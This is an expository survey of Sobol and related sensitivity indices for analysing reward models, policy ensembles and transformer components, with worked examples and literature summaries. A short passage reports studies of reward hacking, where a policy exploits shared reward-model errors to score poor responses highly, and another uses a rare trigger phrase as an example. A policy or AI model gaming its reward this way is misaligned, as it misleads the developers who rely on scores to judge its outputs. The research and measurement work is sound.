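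In four test flows, the lowest wavenumbers had the largest Sobol indices, followed by those near the limit of the simulation's resolution. Those in the middle had small indices. Guan and colleagues find this physically plausible because the large swirls hold 92% to 95% of the kinetic energy, while the smallest resolved ones exchange energy with eddies too small for the simulation to resolve. However, an index depends on how much the output changes as an input varies, so a large share of the energy doesn't guarantee a large index. The software they used, SALib, also samples each wavenumber independently, whereas neighbouring wavenumbers in a real flow tend to change together.

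An earlier version of the policy had five more inputs, which described the flow near each point. Their first-order indices were almost zero, so Guan and colleagues concluded that the policy didn't depend on them and removed them. Low first-order indices alone can't show that a policy doesn't depend on an input, but the team also got similar results in simulations with and without the five inputs, which is better evidence that the policy could do without them.

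This study and that of Miao and Matveev describe the total-order index incorrectly. They subtract from 1 the share of the variance that remains when input i stays fixed and the others vary, which gives the first-order index. The correct calculation subtracts the variance of E[Y | all inputs but i] divided by the total variance. SALib computes the index correctly, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

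### Components inside a transformer

A network's internal parts can also serve as the inputs of a decomposition. *reward-lens* (2026) splits the score of a transformer-based reward model exactly into contributions from its components, which is possible because the score is a weighted sum of the final internal representation. A network with L layers has 2L + 1 contributions plus a constant. These add up to the score of a single response, so they don't measure how much each component contributes to the variance in scores across responses. A component that adds 3 points to every response's score makes a large contribution but explains none of the differences between responses.

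Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, from Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, measures variation instead. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward block, which processes each word's representation separately. Both add a vector to a running total. The method takes one block at the position where the model is about to answer, and replaces its vector with the one the same block produced for another prompt. The output Y is the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. The index has the form of the Jansen estimator:

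E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var(Y))

A second index uses Y_zero, the output after replacing the vector with zeros. If swapping does more damage than zeroing, wrong information in that block is worse than none, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the block carries content specific to the prompt. If zeroing does more damage, the later layers probably depend more on the block producing some output than on what that output is.

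The experiments tested two small language models, GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on three tasks with 500 prompt pairs each. For factual recall in GPT-2 small, three standard measures ranked the first feed-forward block between 9th and 13th of 24 blocks. Its swap index ranked 1st and was 2.31 times its deletion index. In one case, the prompt was about who owns Yahoo! Tech, and the replacement vector came from a prompt about the location of the Cologne Carnival. The correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from 1st to 95th among the model's predictions.

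Guo and colleagues controlled the choice of the second prompt to find out what information the block carried. The block's swap index was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both subject and relation (such as citizenship). It was 0.172 when they shared the subject and 0.081 when they shared the relation, so the block mainly carried the relation. A late attention block showed the opposite pattern, with its index falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared the subject. This design is also factorial, with the differences between prompts as the factors.

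When the model kept only the two blocks ranked highest by the swap index and the other 22 contributed nothing, it still answered 70.0% of the factual questions correctly. With the two blocks ranked highest by deletion, it answered 57.4% correctly.

A true Sobol index can't exceed 1, so Guo and colleagues treat an estimate above 1 as a warning that an intervention has pushed the network into an unrealistic state, and they exclude that block. Sampling error can also produce an estimate above 1. Their interpretation is easier to justify for swaps than for deletions, because a vector of zeros isn't a random draw from the block's normal outputs. If deleting a block lowered Y by two standard deviations on every prompt, its index would be 4/2 = 2 even if the block explained none of the variation between prompts. An estimate below 1 doesn't show that an intervention is realistic. The swap index also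 depends on how similar the paired prompts are, and Guo and colleagues chose each partner from the ten nearest prompts by output and layer contributions.

### Which features make an ensemble disagree

A third analysis combines features with an ensemble. For an input x, let r_m(x) be the score from member m of an ensemble of M models, after removing any arbitrary constant, and let r̄(x) be the average over members. The variance across members,

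u(x) = Σ [r_m(x) − r̄(x)]² / (M − 1)

estimates the epistemic uncertainty at x. It is an ordinary function of x, so the analyst can vary the features and compute Sobol indices for u instead of for the score.

| Question | What varies | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Which features does this model respond to? | Features | Score of one model |
| Which sources make retrained models disagree? | Data, seed, reward | Score of one response |
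| Which features increase the disagreement? | Features | u(x), from the whole ensemble |

In the toy reward from the first section, length accounts for over 99.9% of the variance of u(x) if the features are normally distributed, although correctness dominates the average model's scores. A two-level test could miss the effect of length completely, because disagreement grows with the square of the distance from the average length. Responses one standard deviation shorter and one standard deviation longer than average therefore have the same u(x), and a middle level is needed to show the difference.

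In *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) used gradients instead of Sobol indices to measure how a network's predictive uncertainty responds to each feature. Their networks have a probability distribution over the weights and a random extra input that represents unobserved influences. For each test case, they drew 200 sets of weights and, for each set, 200 values of the extra input. The epistemic part of the variance is the variance between the average predictions of different sets of weights, and the aleatoric part is the average variance under fixed weights. Divided by the total variance, these are the first-order Sobol index of the weights and the total-order index of the random input. They then took the derivative of the square root of each part with respect to each feature and averaged its absolute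 value over the test cases.

In an artificial example, the first feature determined the average output and the second determined only the amount of noise. The method attributed epistemic uncertainty to the first and aleatoric uncertainty to the second. The result was more useful on a dataset of ship engines, where the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor never changed in the training data. The network learned no effect for either, so they barely influenced its predictions, but moving either one away from its usual value made those predictions very uncertain.

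The same could happen to a reward model whose training data contains no bullet points. A Sobol analysis would find this only if some of the test inputs contained bullet points, because an input that never varies has an index of zero. The test inputs should therefore cover the responses that the reward model will score in use, including kinds missing from its training data. Sobol indices also have an advantage over these gradients, which Depeweg and colleagues acknowledge consider each variable in isolation. Total-order indices include interactions between variables, so they would reflect an ensemble's disagreement even if it occurred only on responses that are both long and enthusiastic.

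More recent methods explain the uncertainty of a single prediction. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one that divides each ensemble member's prediction among the features and then takes the variance of each feature's contribution across members. These variances needn't add up to u(x). If one feature's contribution rises from one member to the next by exactly as much as another's falls, both features can have large variances even though the members make the same prediction.

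Schiller and colleagues compare versions of this approach on wine data and handwritten digits, using eight metrics. One metric replaces the highest-ranked features and records how far the uncertainty falls. Others test whether repeated runs give the same explanation and whether it stays stable when the input changes slightly. Versions that use gradients were more consistent than those that perturb the input. This is partly expected, because explanation methods that rely on random sampling add their own variance, which looks like uncertainty in the model. Agreement between methods was low, and no single metric was enough to judge them.

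They also introduce a property called conveyance, which requires that a deliberate increase in epistemic uncertainty show up in the attributions. A developer could test the indices of u(x) for conveyance by removing every response with bullet points from the training data, retraining the ensemble and checking whether the index for format rises. The index might not rise, because ensemble members trained on the same incomplete data can all make the same predictions for responses with bullet points. If it doesn't, a low index for any other feature wouldn't show that the training data covers that feature.

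## When a high or low index misleads

Even exact Sobol indices can mislead. Nearly all the calculations below have no sampling error, so a larger sample wouldn't correct the mistakes they illustrate.

### Interactions

Let y = x₁x₂, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. At any value of x₁, y averages to x₁ · 0 = 0, so the first-order index of x₁ is 0. The same is true of x₂. All the variance comes from the interaction, so both total-order indices are 1. An analyst who kept only the inputs with large first-order indices would discard both.

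The warning sign is that the first-order indices sum to well under 1. Estimating indices for pairs then shows which inputs interact.

Total-order indices can mislead in the opposite direction. Although T₁ = 1, learning x₁ alone may not settle the value of y, and it does not reduce the variance of y on average. If x₁ turns out to be 0, y is 0, but if x₁ turns out to be 3, the variance of y rises from 1 to 9. Averaged over x₁, the remaining variance is still 1.

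Training data and seeds could affect a response's score only through their interaction. Suppose each data sample raises the score under half of the seeds and lowers it by the same amount under the other half, and each seed does the same across data samples. A nested design would give the data a first-order index of 0 and the seed a total-order index of 1, so a developer might conclude that the data don't matter. A crossed design would show that the seed has no main effect either.

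### Correlated inputs

The indices are shares of the variance only if the inputs are independent, and features of natural text often aren't. Answers with more supporting detail, for example, are usually longer.

An input that a model doesn't use can have a high first-order index if it is correlated with one the model uses. Suppose y = x₁, where x₁ and an unused input x₂ are standard normal with correlation 0.9. The mean of y given x₂ is 0.9x₂, which has variance 0.81. Since y has variance 1, the first-order index of x₂ is 0.81. If x₁ is the amount of detail in a response and x₂ is its length, a binning or rank-based estimate from natural responses would attribute 81% of the variance to length, even though the reward model doesn't use it. The total-order index of x₂ is 0, because y can't vary once x₁ is fixed.

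If instead y = x₁ + x₂, both inputs matter equally, and the variance of y is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. At a given x₁, y averages 1.9x₁, which has variance 3.61, so S₁ = 3.61/3.8 = 0.95. At a given x₂, x₁ still has variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so T₁ = 0.19/3.8 = 0.05. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) gives general formulas for such sums, which produce the first four rows of the table. The next subsection explains the Shapley effects in the last column.

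| Function | Correlation | First-order (x₁, x₂) | Total-order (x₁, x₂) | Shapley (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 1, 0.81 | 0.19, 0 | 0.595, 0.405 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.9 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ | −0.9 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

When inputs are independent, an input's total-order index is never smaller than its first-order index. A first-order index clearly above the total-order index is therefore a sign of dependence, as are first-order indices that sum to more than 1. But negatively correlated inputs may show neither sign. For example, if x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of −0.9, the indices of x₁ + x₂ look like those of a function with a strong interaction, although it has none.

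The two distortions can also cancel. Iooss and Prieur analyse y = x₁ + x₂x₃, where x₁ and x₃ are correlated. Their formulas give x₃ a first-order and a total-order index of 0.25 when all three variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.71. Equal indices normally mean that an input doesn't interact with the others, but x₃ enters this function only through its product with x₂. The indices alone can't rule out dependence between inputs, so the analyst has to check for it by computing the inputs' correlations and plotting them against each other.

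A low total-order index can also mislead when inputs are correlated. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) points out that both inputs of x₁ + x₂ have a total-order index of 0 if they are perfectly correlated. Either input is redundant given the other, but removing both would discard all the information about the output. It is safer to remove one input at a time and recompute the indices, or to treat correlated inputs as a single group. The group's indices keep their usual meaning if the group is independent of the other inputs.

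### Shapley effects

In 2014 Art Owen proposed dividing the variance among the inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, studied the measure for dependent inputs and called it the Shapley effect. An input's Shapley effect is how much it adds to the explained share of the variance when the inputs are revealed one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

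For y = x₁ + x₂ with correlation 0.9, x₁ explains a fraction 0.95 of the output variance if it is counted first and adds 0.05 if it is counted second, so its Shapley effect is 0.5. With two inputs, the Shapley effect is always the average of S and T.

Owen and Prieur (2016) argue for Shapley effects in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*. Shapley effects are never negative, and they divide the whole variance among the inputs even when the inputs are dependent. One extension of the Hoeffding decomposition to dependent inputs can give negative importance to an input that the function uses, which ranks it below an unused input with importance zero. That extension also fails for correlated normal inputs.

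Shapley effects take more computation because they depend on every subset of the inputs. *Computing Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis* (2021) reduced the computation for k inputs from k! · k to 2ᵏ, or from about 36 million to 1,024 for ten inputs.

The last four rows of the table all have Shapley effects of 0.5, although they cover different cases: a sum of independent inputs, a sum with strong positive correlation, a sum with strong negative correlation, and a pure interaction. To tell these cases apart, an analyst also has to report S, T and the correlations.

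A more serious objection is that an unused input can still get credit. In the first row, x₂ has a Shapley effect of 0.405 although the function ignores it. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) call this problem "Shapley's joke" in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*. Cho and Joseph show how extreme it can be with y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, where x₃ has correlation 0.9 with x₁. Despite its tiny coefficient, x₃ has a Shapley effect of 0.20.

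Herin and colleagues' remedy, proportional marginal effects, divides the variance in proportion to what each input adds. With two inputs, each one's share is its total-order index divided by the sum of the two indices. For y = x₁, the shares are 1 and 0, and for y = x₁ + x₂ they are 0.5 each. In Cho and Joseph's example, x₃ gets 0.0000005. If inputs are perfectly correlated, however, no method can be used to determine from the data which one the function uses. Noise in the output also gives an unused input a positive estimated total-order index, so Cho and Joseph first select the inputs that matter and divide the variance only among those.

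Whether it is a mistake to assign importance to an input the model doesn't use depends on the question. In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) study an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Race wasn't among its inputs, but they want a method that can assign it importance, because other variables may carry the same information. This approach is right for assessing fairness but would be wrong for deciding whether a reward model's score changes when only the length of a response changes.

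Saha and colleagues take a causal approach, which attributes variance to the independent noise that enters at each feature. It requires a known causal graph of the features with no hidden common causes, and the result can depend entirely on that graph. In the earlier example, where y = x₁ and the features have correlation 0.9, x₂ gets none of the variance if x₁ causes x₂ but 81% if x₂ causes x₁, although the function and the data are the same.

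### Realistic and unrealistic inputs

The analyst also has to decide how to sample correlated features. *Marginal sampling* draws each feature independently of the others, as ordinary pick-freeze does. *Conditional sampling* draws each feature from the values that occur together with the other features' values.

Marginal sampling shows which inputs a function uses. Regardless of how the inputs are correlated in real data, it gives x₂ indices of zero for y = x₁ and gives both inputs 0.5 for y = x₁ + x₂. Conditional sampling shows which inputs carry information about the output in the population. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), evaluating the model on unrealistic inputs is a real drawback for this second purpose, not just a modelling convenience.

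Mase and colleagues give examples of impossible input combinations, including people who graduated from high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. A model's output on such combinations may be meaningless and can distort the indices. One of their test functions is y = x₁x₂(1 − x₃), where each input is 0 or 1 and the combination (1, 1, 0) is impossible. On the seven possible combinations, y is always 0. If an analyst samples all eight with equal probability, the impossible one produces all the variance, and every input gets a first-order index of 1/7 and a total-order index of 4/7.

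Someone could also exploit this weakness. Mase and colleagues cite work by Slack and others in which an algorithm treated real people unfairly but passed as fair because it behaved differently on the artificial inputs that the explanation methods used.

Conditional sampling also has problems. Owen and Prieur consider a case where the only possible inputs are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). When x₁ is 1, x₂ must be 0, so pick-freeze has nothing to vary. Estimating how features occur together also takes a lot of data. Conditional sampling can also make a heavily used feature look unimportant, because if a model splits its weight between two nearly identical features, each gets a low total-order index, as in the second row of the table.

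In *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), switching from marginal to conditional sampling changed the ranking of features, especially strongly correlated ones such as latitude and longitude. The rank correlation between the two rankings was about 0.8 for insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 for California housing data. The paper recommends reporting both when features are strongly correlated.

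When a reward model is used to train a policy, the policy can learn to write responses unlike any in the preference data. A high score for a combination of features that no human writer would produce is therefore a real weakness in the reward model. The test should include unusual inputs but exclude impossible ones, such as a one-word answer with ten bullet points.

### The distribution of the inputs

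Even with independent inputs and an additive function, the ranking of inputs can depend on their assumed ranges. Let y = 2x₁ + x₂, with both standard deviations equal to 1. The variance is 4 + 1 = 5, so x₁ has an index of 0.8. Raising the standard deviation of x₂ to 4 increases the variance to 4 + 16 = 20, and the index of x₁ falls to 0.2, even though the output responds to x₁ as before.

The indices don't reveal this problem, so the analyst has to recompute them under another plausible input distribution. In a reward model study, the analyst might calculate them once with response lengths from the preference data and again with lengths from the current policy's responses. If the ranking changes, the report should give both results. The variances are also worth reporting, since the part due to x₁ is 4 in both cases.

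Comparing Sobol indices between models can also mislead, because each index is a share of that model's own total variance. Suppose correctness contributes 4 to the variance of a reward model's scores and length contributes 1. After retraining, both contribute 1. The index for length has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 because the new model is less sensitive to correctness, even though its response to length hasn't changed.

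The developer sets the distribution of each source of uncertainty by choosing how to vary the training. If a model's output behaved like a simple average of its training data, training on random 30% subsets would produce about 2.3 times as much variance as training on full-size bootstrap samples. A data variance of 0.30 would become 0.70. With a seed variance of 0.20 and no interaction between data and seed, the share attributed to the data would rise from 60% to 78% only because the resampling method changed.

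### Two-peaked outputs and rare failures

Two different distributions can have the same variance. Suppose that under one value of a training setting, the scores of retrained models follow a standard normal distribution, while under another value they cluster tightly around 1 and −1 in equal numbers. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance of about 1. The setting's first-order index is therefore 0, although the setting determines whether the models fall into two opposing groups. A histogram for each value would show the difference.

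The *delta index*, which Francom and Nachtsheim include in their comparison, measures how much the whole distribution of the output changes when the analyst fixes an input:

δ_i = ½ E[∫ |p(y) − p(y | x_i)| dy]

Here p(y) is the overall density of the output and p(y | x_i) is its density at a given value of the input. The delta index lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 only if the output is independent of the input. If the two settings above are equally likely, the index is about 0.5.

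In Francom and Nachtsheim's model of material stress, fixing one parameter at a particular value produced a two-peaked distribution. The delta index also reversed the order of the second and third most important parameters. An increasing transformation of the output, such as a logarithm, doesn't change the delta index, which is useful when a policy's output could be either a probability or its logarithm. But the index doesn't identify individual interactions, and estimating whole densities takes many runs, so an ensemble of 50 is probably too small without a good surrogate.

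A low index can also mislead when an input causes rare but large failures. Suppose response scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, except that a trigger phrase, present in one prompt in 10,000, lowers the score by 10 points. The phrase adds 10² × 0.0001 = 0.01 to the variance, so its index is about 1%, but it causes more than 99% of the scores below −5. A pick-freeze analysis with 1,000 rows has an 82% chance of never drawing the phrase, in which case the phrase's estimated index would be exactly 0.

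Changing the output to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise fixes this. If scores below −5 count as failures, the trigger's index is close to 1. The analyst also has to include suspected triggers deliberately and weight the results by how often those triggers occur in use. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) adapts Shapley effects to failure events with correlated inputs, and *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) extends the approach to many inputs.

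*Entropy-based measures* suit categorical outputs, such as a policy's actions. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. A common measure of an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is mutual information, calculated as the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. A counterpart of the first-order index is the mutual information between an input and the chosen action, divided by the entropy of the action.

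Entropy gives more weight than variance to disagreement about rare actions. Suppose half the members of an ensemble give an action a probability of 0.001 and half give it 0.020. The variance is the same as if the two probabilities were 0.500 and 0.519, but the mutual information is about 29 times as large. If the action is dangerous, the disagreement between 0.001 and 0.020 matters much more, because half the members consider the action 20 times as likely as the others do.

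Variance still has advantages, including a direct connection to accuracy. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) uses entropy for aleatoric uncertainty but measures epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the class probabilities, summed over the classes. This sum equals how much the ensemble's Brier score, a squared-error measure of probability forecasts, improves on the average score of its members.

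*A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (2026) offers first-order and total indices for models with correlated inputs. These indices measure statistical dependence instead of variance, and they can also handle outputs that are whole functions.

The delta index and mutual information of a single input can miss interactions, just as the first-order index can. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, then y = x₁x₂ has the same distribution whatever the value of x₁. All three measures are therefore zero for x₁, although x₁ and x₂ together determine y.

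### Errors that every model shares

Suppose every reward model in an ensemble adds half a point for each standard deviation of length, and the models differ only by random errors with variance 0.01. Every model then gives 1.5 points too many to a worthless response three standard deviations longer than average, but the standard deviation across the ensemble is only 0.1. A decomposition over retrained models would divide the variance of 0.01 between data and seed, and the length bias would not affect the result.

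In 2023, *Helping or Herding?* tested reward ensembles against reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model to get high scores for poor responses. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs, but didn't eliminate it because some errors were similar in every member.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that adding reward models to an ensemble averages out their independent errors, so the policy converges to the one that is best under the average reward. If that average is biased, the policy converges to the wrong one.

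According to *Position*, a model with high bias also overestimates aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in its data. For example, a model too simple to represent a real pattern may treat it as randomness, and all the members of an ensemble can make the same mistake. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that an ensemble's spread can still be trustworthy locally if the ensemble is calibrated. But it also proves that a calibrated spread can't include bias, so the analyst has to look for bias another way.

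*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows that a variance analysis can completely miss a shared bias. Kishore simulated scores for 120 short texts by language learners. In the simulation, three language models scored every text five times with each of four versions of the instructions, and three human raters scored the same texts. The language models, unlike the human raters, were set to give longer texts higher scores.

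The usual checks gave good results. Repeated scores from one model with one prompt had a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94. Differences between the texts accounted for 67.5% of the variance, and disagreement between models about particular texts, the largest source of error, accounted for 9.5%. The average score across models and prompts correlated at 0.88 with the human average. The two averages differed by only 0.01 standard deviations, because Kishore had set the models' overall level to match the humans'.

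Kishore found the length bias only by comparing the difference between model and human scores with the length of the text. The models gave an extra 0.23 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, for each standard deviation of length. The variance analysis had counted this bias as real differences between the texts, which made the scores look more reliable. Those differences had a variance of 1.09 in the models' scores and 0.87 in the humans'. A length bias of 0.23 would add about 0.05 directly and about 0.17 through the correlation between length and quality, which explains the whole gap.

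The example shows how to look for a bias, but not how common such biases are, because Kishore built this one into the data. The analyst can compute the reward model's error, which is its score minus a trusted human score on the same scale, and decompose the variance of that error over features. In the half-point example above, length accounts for 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or 96%, of the variance. The result is only as reliable as the human scores, since people can also reward length without meaning to.

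### What an index establishes about reliance

Mase and colleagues distinguish three ways a variable can be important: changing it changes the real outcome, removing it makes predictions less accurate, or changing it changes the model's prediction. Sobol indices for a fixed model measure only the third, and only if the analyst varies each feature independently. A large total-order index then shows that the model's output changes with the feature somewhere in the tested range. A small one shows that the feature makes little difference on average over that range, though the feature can still matter on rare inputs. Indices computed from natural responses, whose features are correlated, show only that a feature is associated with the score.

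Sobol indices describe the trained model, so they don't show whether retraining without a feature would remove the dependence on it. Suppose a reward model uses only x₁, so x₁ has an index of 1 and x₂ an index of 0, but the two features have a correlation of 0.9. If the developer removes x₁ and retrains, the new model can use x₂ to recover 81% of the variance of the old scores. A reward model that no longer has access to length might use the number of bullet points in the same way. Testing for this requires retraining without length and then measuring how the new model responds to both length and the number of bullet points.

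In a crossed experiment on sources of uncertainty, the developer assigns the data and seed to each training run, so the indices describe the causal effects of those choices. Indices from an ensemble of existing models don't support the same conclusion, because models trained on more data may also differ in other ways, such as their learning rate.

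## Using the decomposition to collect data and limit trust

A developer who finds that retrained models disagree can collect data to reduce the disagreement, or can rely less on the outputs it affects. The first-order index helps with the first choice because the variance of any output splits exactly into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X_i]) + E[Var(Y | X_i)]

The first part equals S_i · Var(Y) by definition. The second is the average variance that remains once someone knows X_i, so

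E[Var(Y | X_i)] = (1 − S_i) · Var(Y)

If a developer could learn the exact value of one input, learning the one with the largest S_i would remove the most variance on average. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for stochastic chemical kinetics* (2013) gives the same rule for choosing which parameter to measure, but notes that a perfectly precise measurement is an idealisation. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) adds the condition that every input costs the same to determine.

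The reduction is also only an average. In the example function y = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, learning x₁ reduces the variance from 6 to 2 on average, but raises it to 9 if x₁ turns out to be 2.

A near-zero total-order index T_i supports a different decision, to stop varying the input. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024), an analyst can safely fix such an input at any reasonable constant. The choice of constant matters because, if the input has a linear effect, fixing it at its mean gives a mean squared error of T_i times the output variance, and fixing it three standard deviations from the mean gives ten times that error.

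A small S_i isn't enough to justify fixing an input. An input can also have a large S_i without having a true value to learn. A random seed is one such input, so training every model with seed 42 removes the seed's variance from the ensemble without making any model more accurate. Averaging models trained with different seeds does reduce the error.

### A labelling budget

Suppose a reward model learns from 2,000 comparisons by doctors, which cost $20 each, and 10,000 comparisons by general annotators, which cost $1 each. The output is the difference between the scores of two medical answers, and its variance across retrained models is 1.00. The doctors' sample contributes 0.50, the general sample 0.30 and the seed 0.20, with no interactions. Each sample's contribution is inversely proportional to its size, and extra data doesn't change the seed's contribution. The developer has $10,000 to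 spend, and another training run costs $500.

| Purchase | Cost | Index of the source | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 more comparisons by doctors | $10,000 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 more general comparisons | $10,000 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Three more seeds, averaging all four models | $1,500 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Spending on the source with the largest index reduces the variance least per dollar. If the developer can afford to run four reward models instead of one, it should pay for the three additional seeds first. Spending the remaining $8,500 on general comparisons would then reduce the total variance to 0.71.

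When a source's variance falls in this way, the first dollar spent on more data reduces it by its current value divided by the cost of replacing the data already collected. That is 0.50/$40,000 for the doctors and 0.30/$10,000 for the general annotators, so the first dollar removes 2.4 times as much variance if it goes to general annotators. The two rates are equal once there are about 15,500 general comparisons, and after that some of the money should go to doctors.

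More labels may also reduce only part of a source's variance. If 0.35 of the doctors' 0.50 depends on which five doctors made the comparisons, 500 more comparisons from the same five would remove only 0.03. To reduce the 0.35, the developer would need to hire different doctors.

When inputs interact, the best pair to learn may not include the best single input. As *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) explains, the index of a pair is S₁ + S₂ + S₁₂, so learning both inputs also removes the variance due to their interaction. For the pure interaction y = x₁x₂, learning just one input doesn't help, but learning both does.

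### Testing the prediction by retraining

These predictions rest on assumptions about how variance falls with more data, which a developer can test directly:

1. Estimate the indices, and write down the predicted variance after a purchase before making it.
2. Add data on the source ranked first. For comparison, spend the same amount on data drawn at random from all the sources.
3. Retrain an ensemble on each enlarged dataset, with the same design and the same number of members as before.
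4. Compare the variance of the output in the two new ensembles with the prediction and with each other.
5. Compare their accuracy on trusted labels, since disagreement can also fall when all the models make the same mistake.

In the example, spending $10,000 on doctors' comparisons should reduce the variance from 1.00 to 0.90. Spending the same amount on both kinds of comparison in their existing proportions should reduce it to 0.87. Choosing data by the largest index would therefore reduce the variance less than buying at random. The two options have to be compared at equal cost, because 10,000 comparisons in the existing proportions would cost about $42,000.

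The test needs many models if the expected change is small. For a single normally distributed output, detecting a fall in variance from 1.00 to 0.85 with 80% probability takes about 1,200 models in each ensemble, while detecting a fall to 0.50 takes about 65. Averaging the variance over many prompts reduces these numbers, but less than proportionally if the same few models are unusual on every prompt. A developer can also run the test without buying labels, by estimating the indices on half of the existing data and treating the other half as the new labels.

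No published study of policies or reward models appears to have run this test. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues recommend more experiments on additives, more molecules with varied linkers and more labels for certain reward models, but don't collect the data and retrain. The reaction task would be an easy place to start, because the 70% of reactions left out of each proxy's training data could supply the new data.

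Their recommendation to study additives is based on the total variance at each step, which the ensemble gives without any Sobol decomposition. It also doesn't specify which reactions to run, since every reaction in the dataset includes an additive.

### Labelling where the ensemble disagrees

Most methods for choosing what to label use total disagreement without decomposing it. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model with a reward model that has 100 extra scoring heads. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and they request a label for the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most across the heads. In one example, the pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

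With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000. Choosing pairs by disagreement explains only part of the gain, because the new method also updates the policy and reward model as labels arrive, while the usual one collects all its labels first. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold gain at a million labels by extending the fitted curves. The labels came from a larger reward model trained on human feedback, and the same model scored the results.

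*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) presents a method for choosing which prompts to label. Each reward model in an ensemble scores 20 responses to a prompt. If the models' top-scoring responses differ widely, the method requests a label. Otherwise, it uses the ensemble's prediction to train the policy. The table compares it with SEA, an earlier method that also seeks out uncertain comparisons, by length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

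| Policy | Labels, AERO | Labels, SEA | Win rate, AERO | Win rate, SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31,500 | 45,300 | 15.3% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27,300 | 45,300 | 11.7% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3-8B (one run) | 18,300 | 27,300 | 44.4% | 44.4% |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels for equal or slightly better results. Singhal and colleagues also ran the control that the retraining test requires, sending the same proportion of prompts for labelling but choosing them at random. The random version had a lower average win rate at every label budget across three seeds. This is good evidence that disagreement is useful for choosing which prompts to label, at least when a reward model supplies consistent labels, as it did here.

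In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), choosing comparisons by disagreement did much worse than choosing them at random on two of 12 simulated control tasks. The paper also uses labels from crowds of human annotators, and warns that these may mix several preferences that its algorithms can't capture.

A decomposition could help with that problem. If annotators are one of the sources of uncertainty and their index is large, a label from one more person won't settle the question, and the developer has to decide whose preferences the model should follow. AERO makes a simpler distinction by discarding pairs for which its reward models individually give each response close to a 50% chance of being preferred, though removing this filter made little difference.

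A full decomposition takes too much computation to run at every step. The 100 heads add less than 5% to the size of the reward model, but a crossed design with ten data samples and four seeds needs 40 training runs. It makes more sense to run the decomposition once before each round of data collection, use it to divide the budget between kinds of prompt and annotator, and then select individual pairs by ordinary disagreement.

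### Variance-aware policy training

When more data is too expensive or arrives too late, a developer can limit how far the policy follows uncertain scores. Banerjee and colleagues do this by changing the penalty that keeps a policy π close to its starting point π₀. Their training objective for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where σ² is the variance of the reward estimate. Ordinary training has the same form with a constant in place of σ². Doubling a response's probability costs 0.69σ², which is 2.8 points if the variance is 4 and 0.17 points if it is 0.25.

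In the simulation with three possible responses, the worst response has the noisiest reward estimate, so it often looks like the best. Taking the variance into account reduced the chance of doing worse than a random choice from 39% to 0.15%. The second figure probably comes from a fitted curve, since 0.15% of the 1,000 simulated sets of rewards is 1.5, which can't be a count. The example also suits the method, which had the exact variances.

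Banerjee and colleagues also give a formula for the best policy under their penalty, with probabilities proportional to π₀ · exp(r/(βσ²)) for a constant β. This can't be correct when the variances differ, because adding 10 to every score shifts the formula's probabilities toward low-variance responses but doesn't change which policy is best. The error doesn't affect the experiments, because the training algorithm uses the penalty directly.

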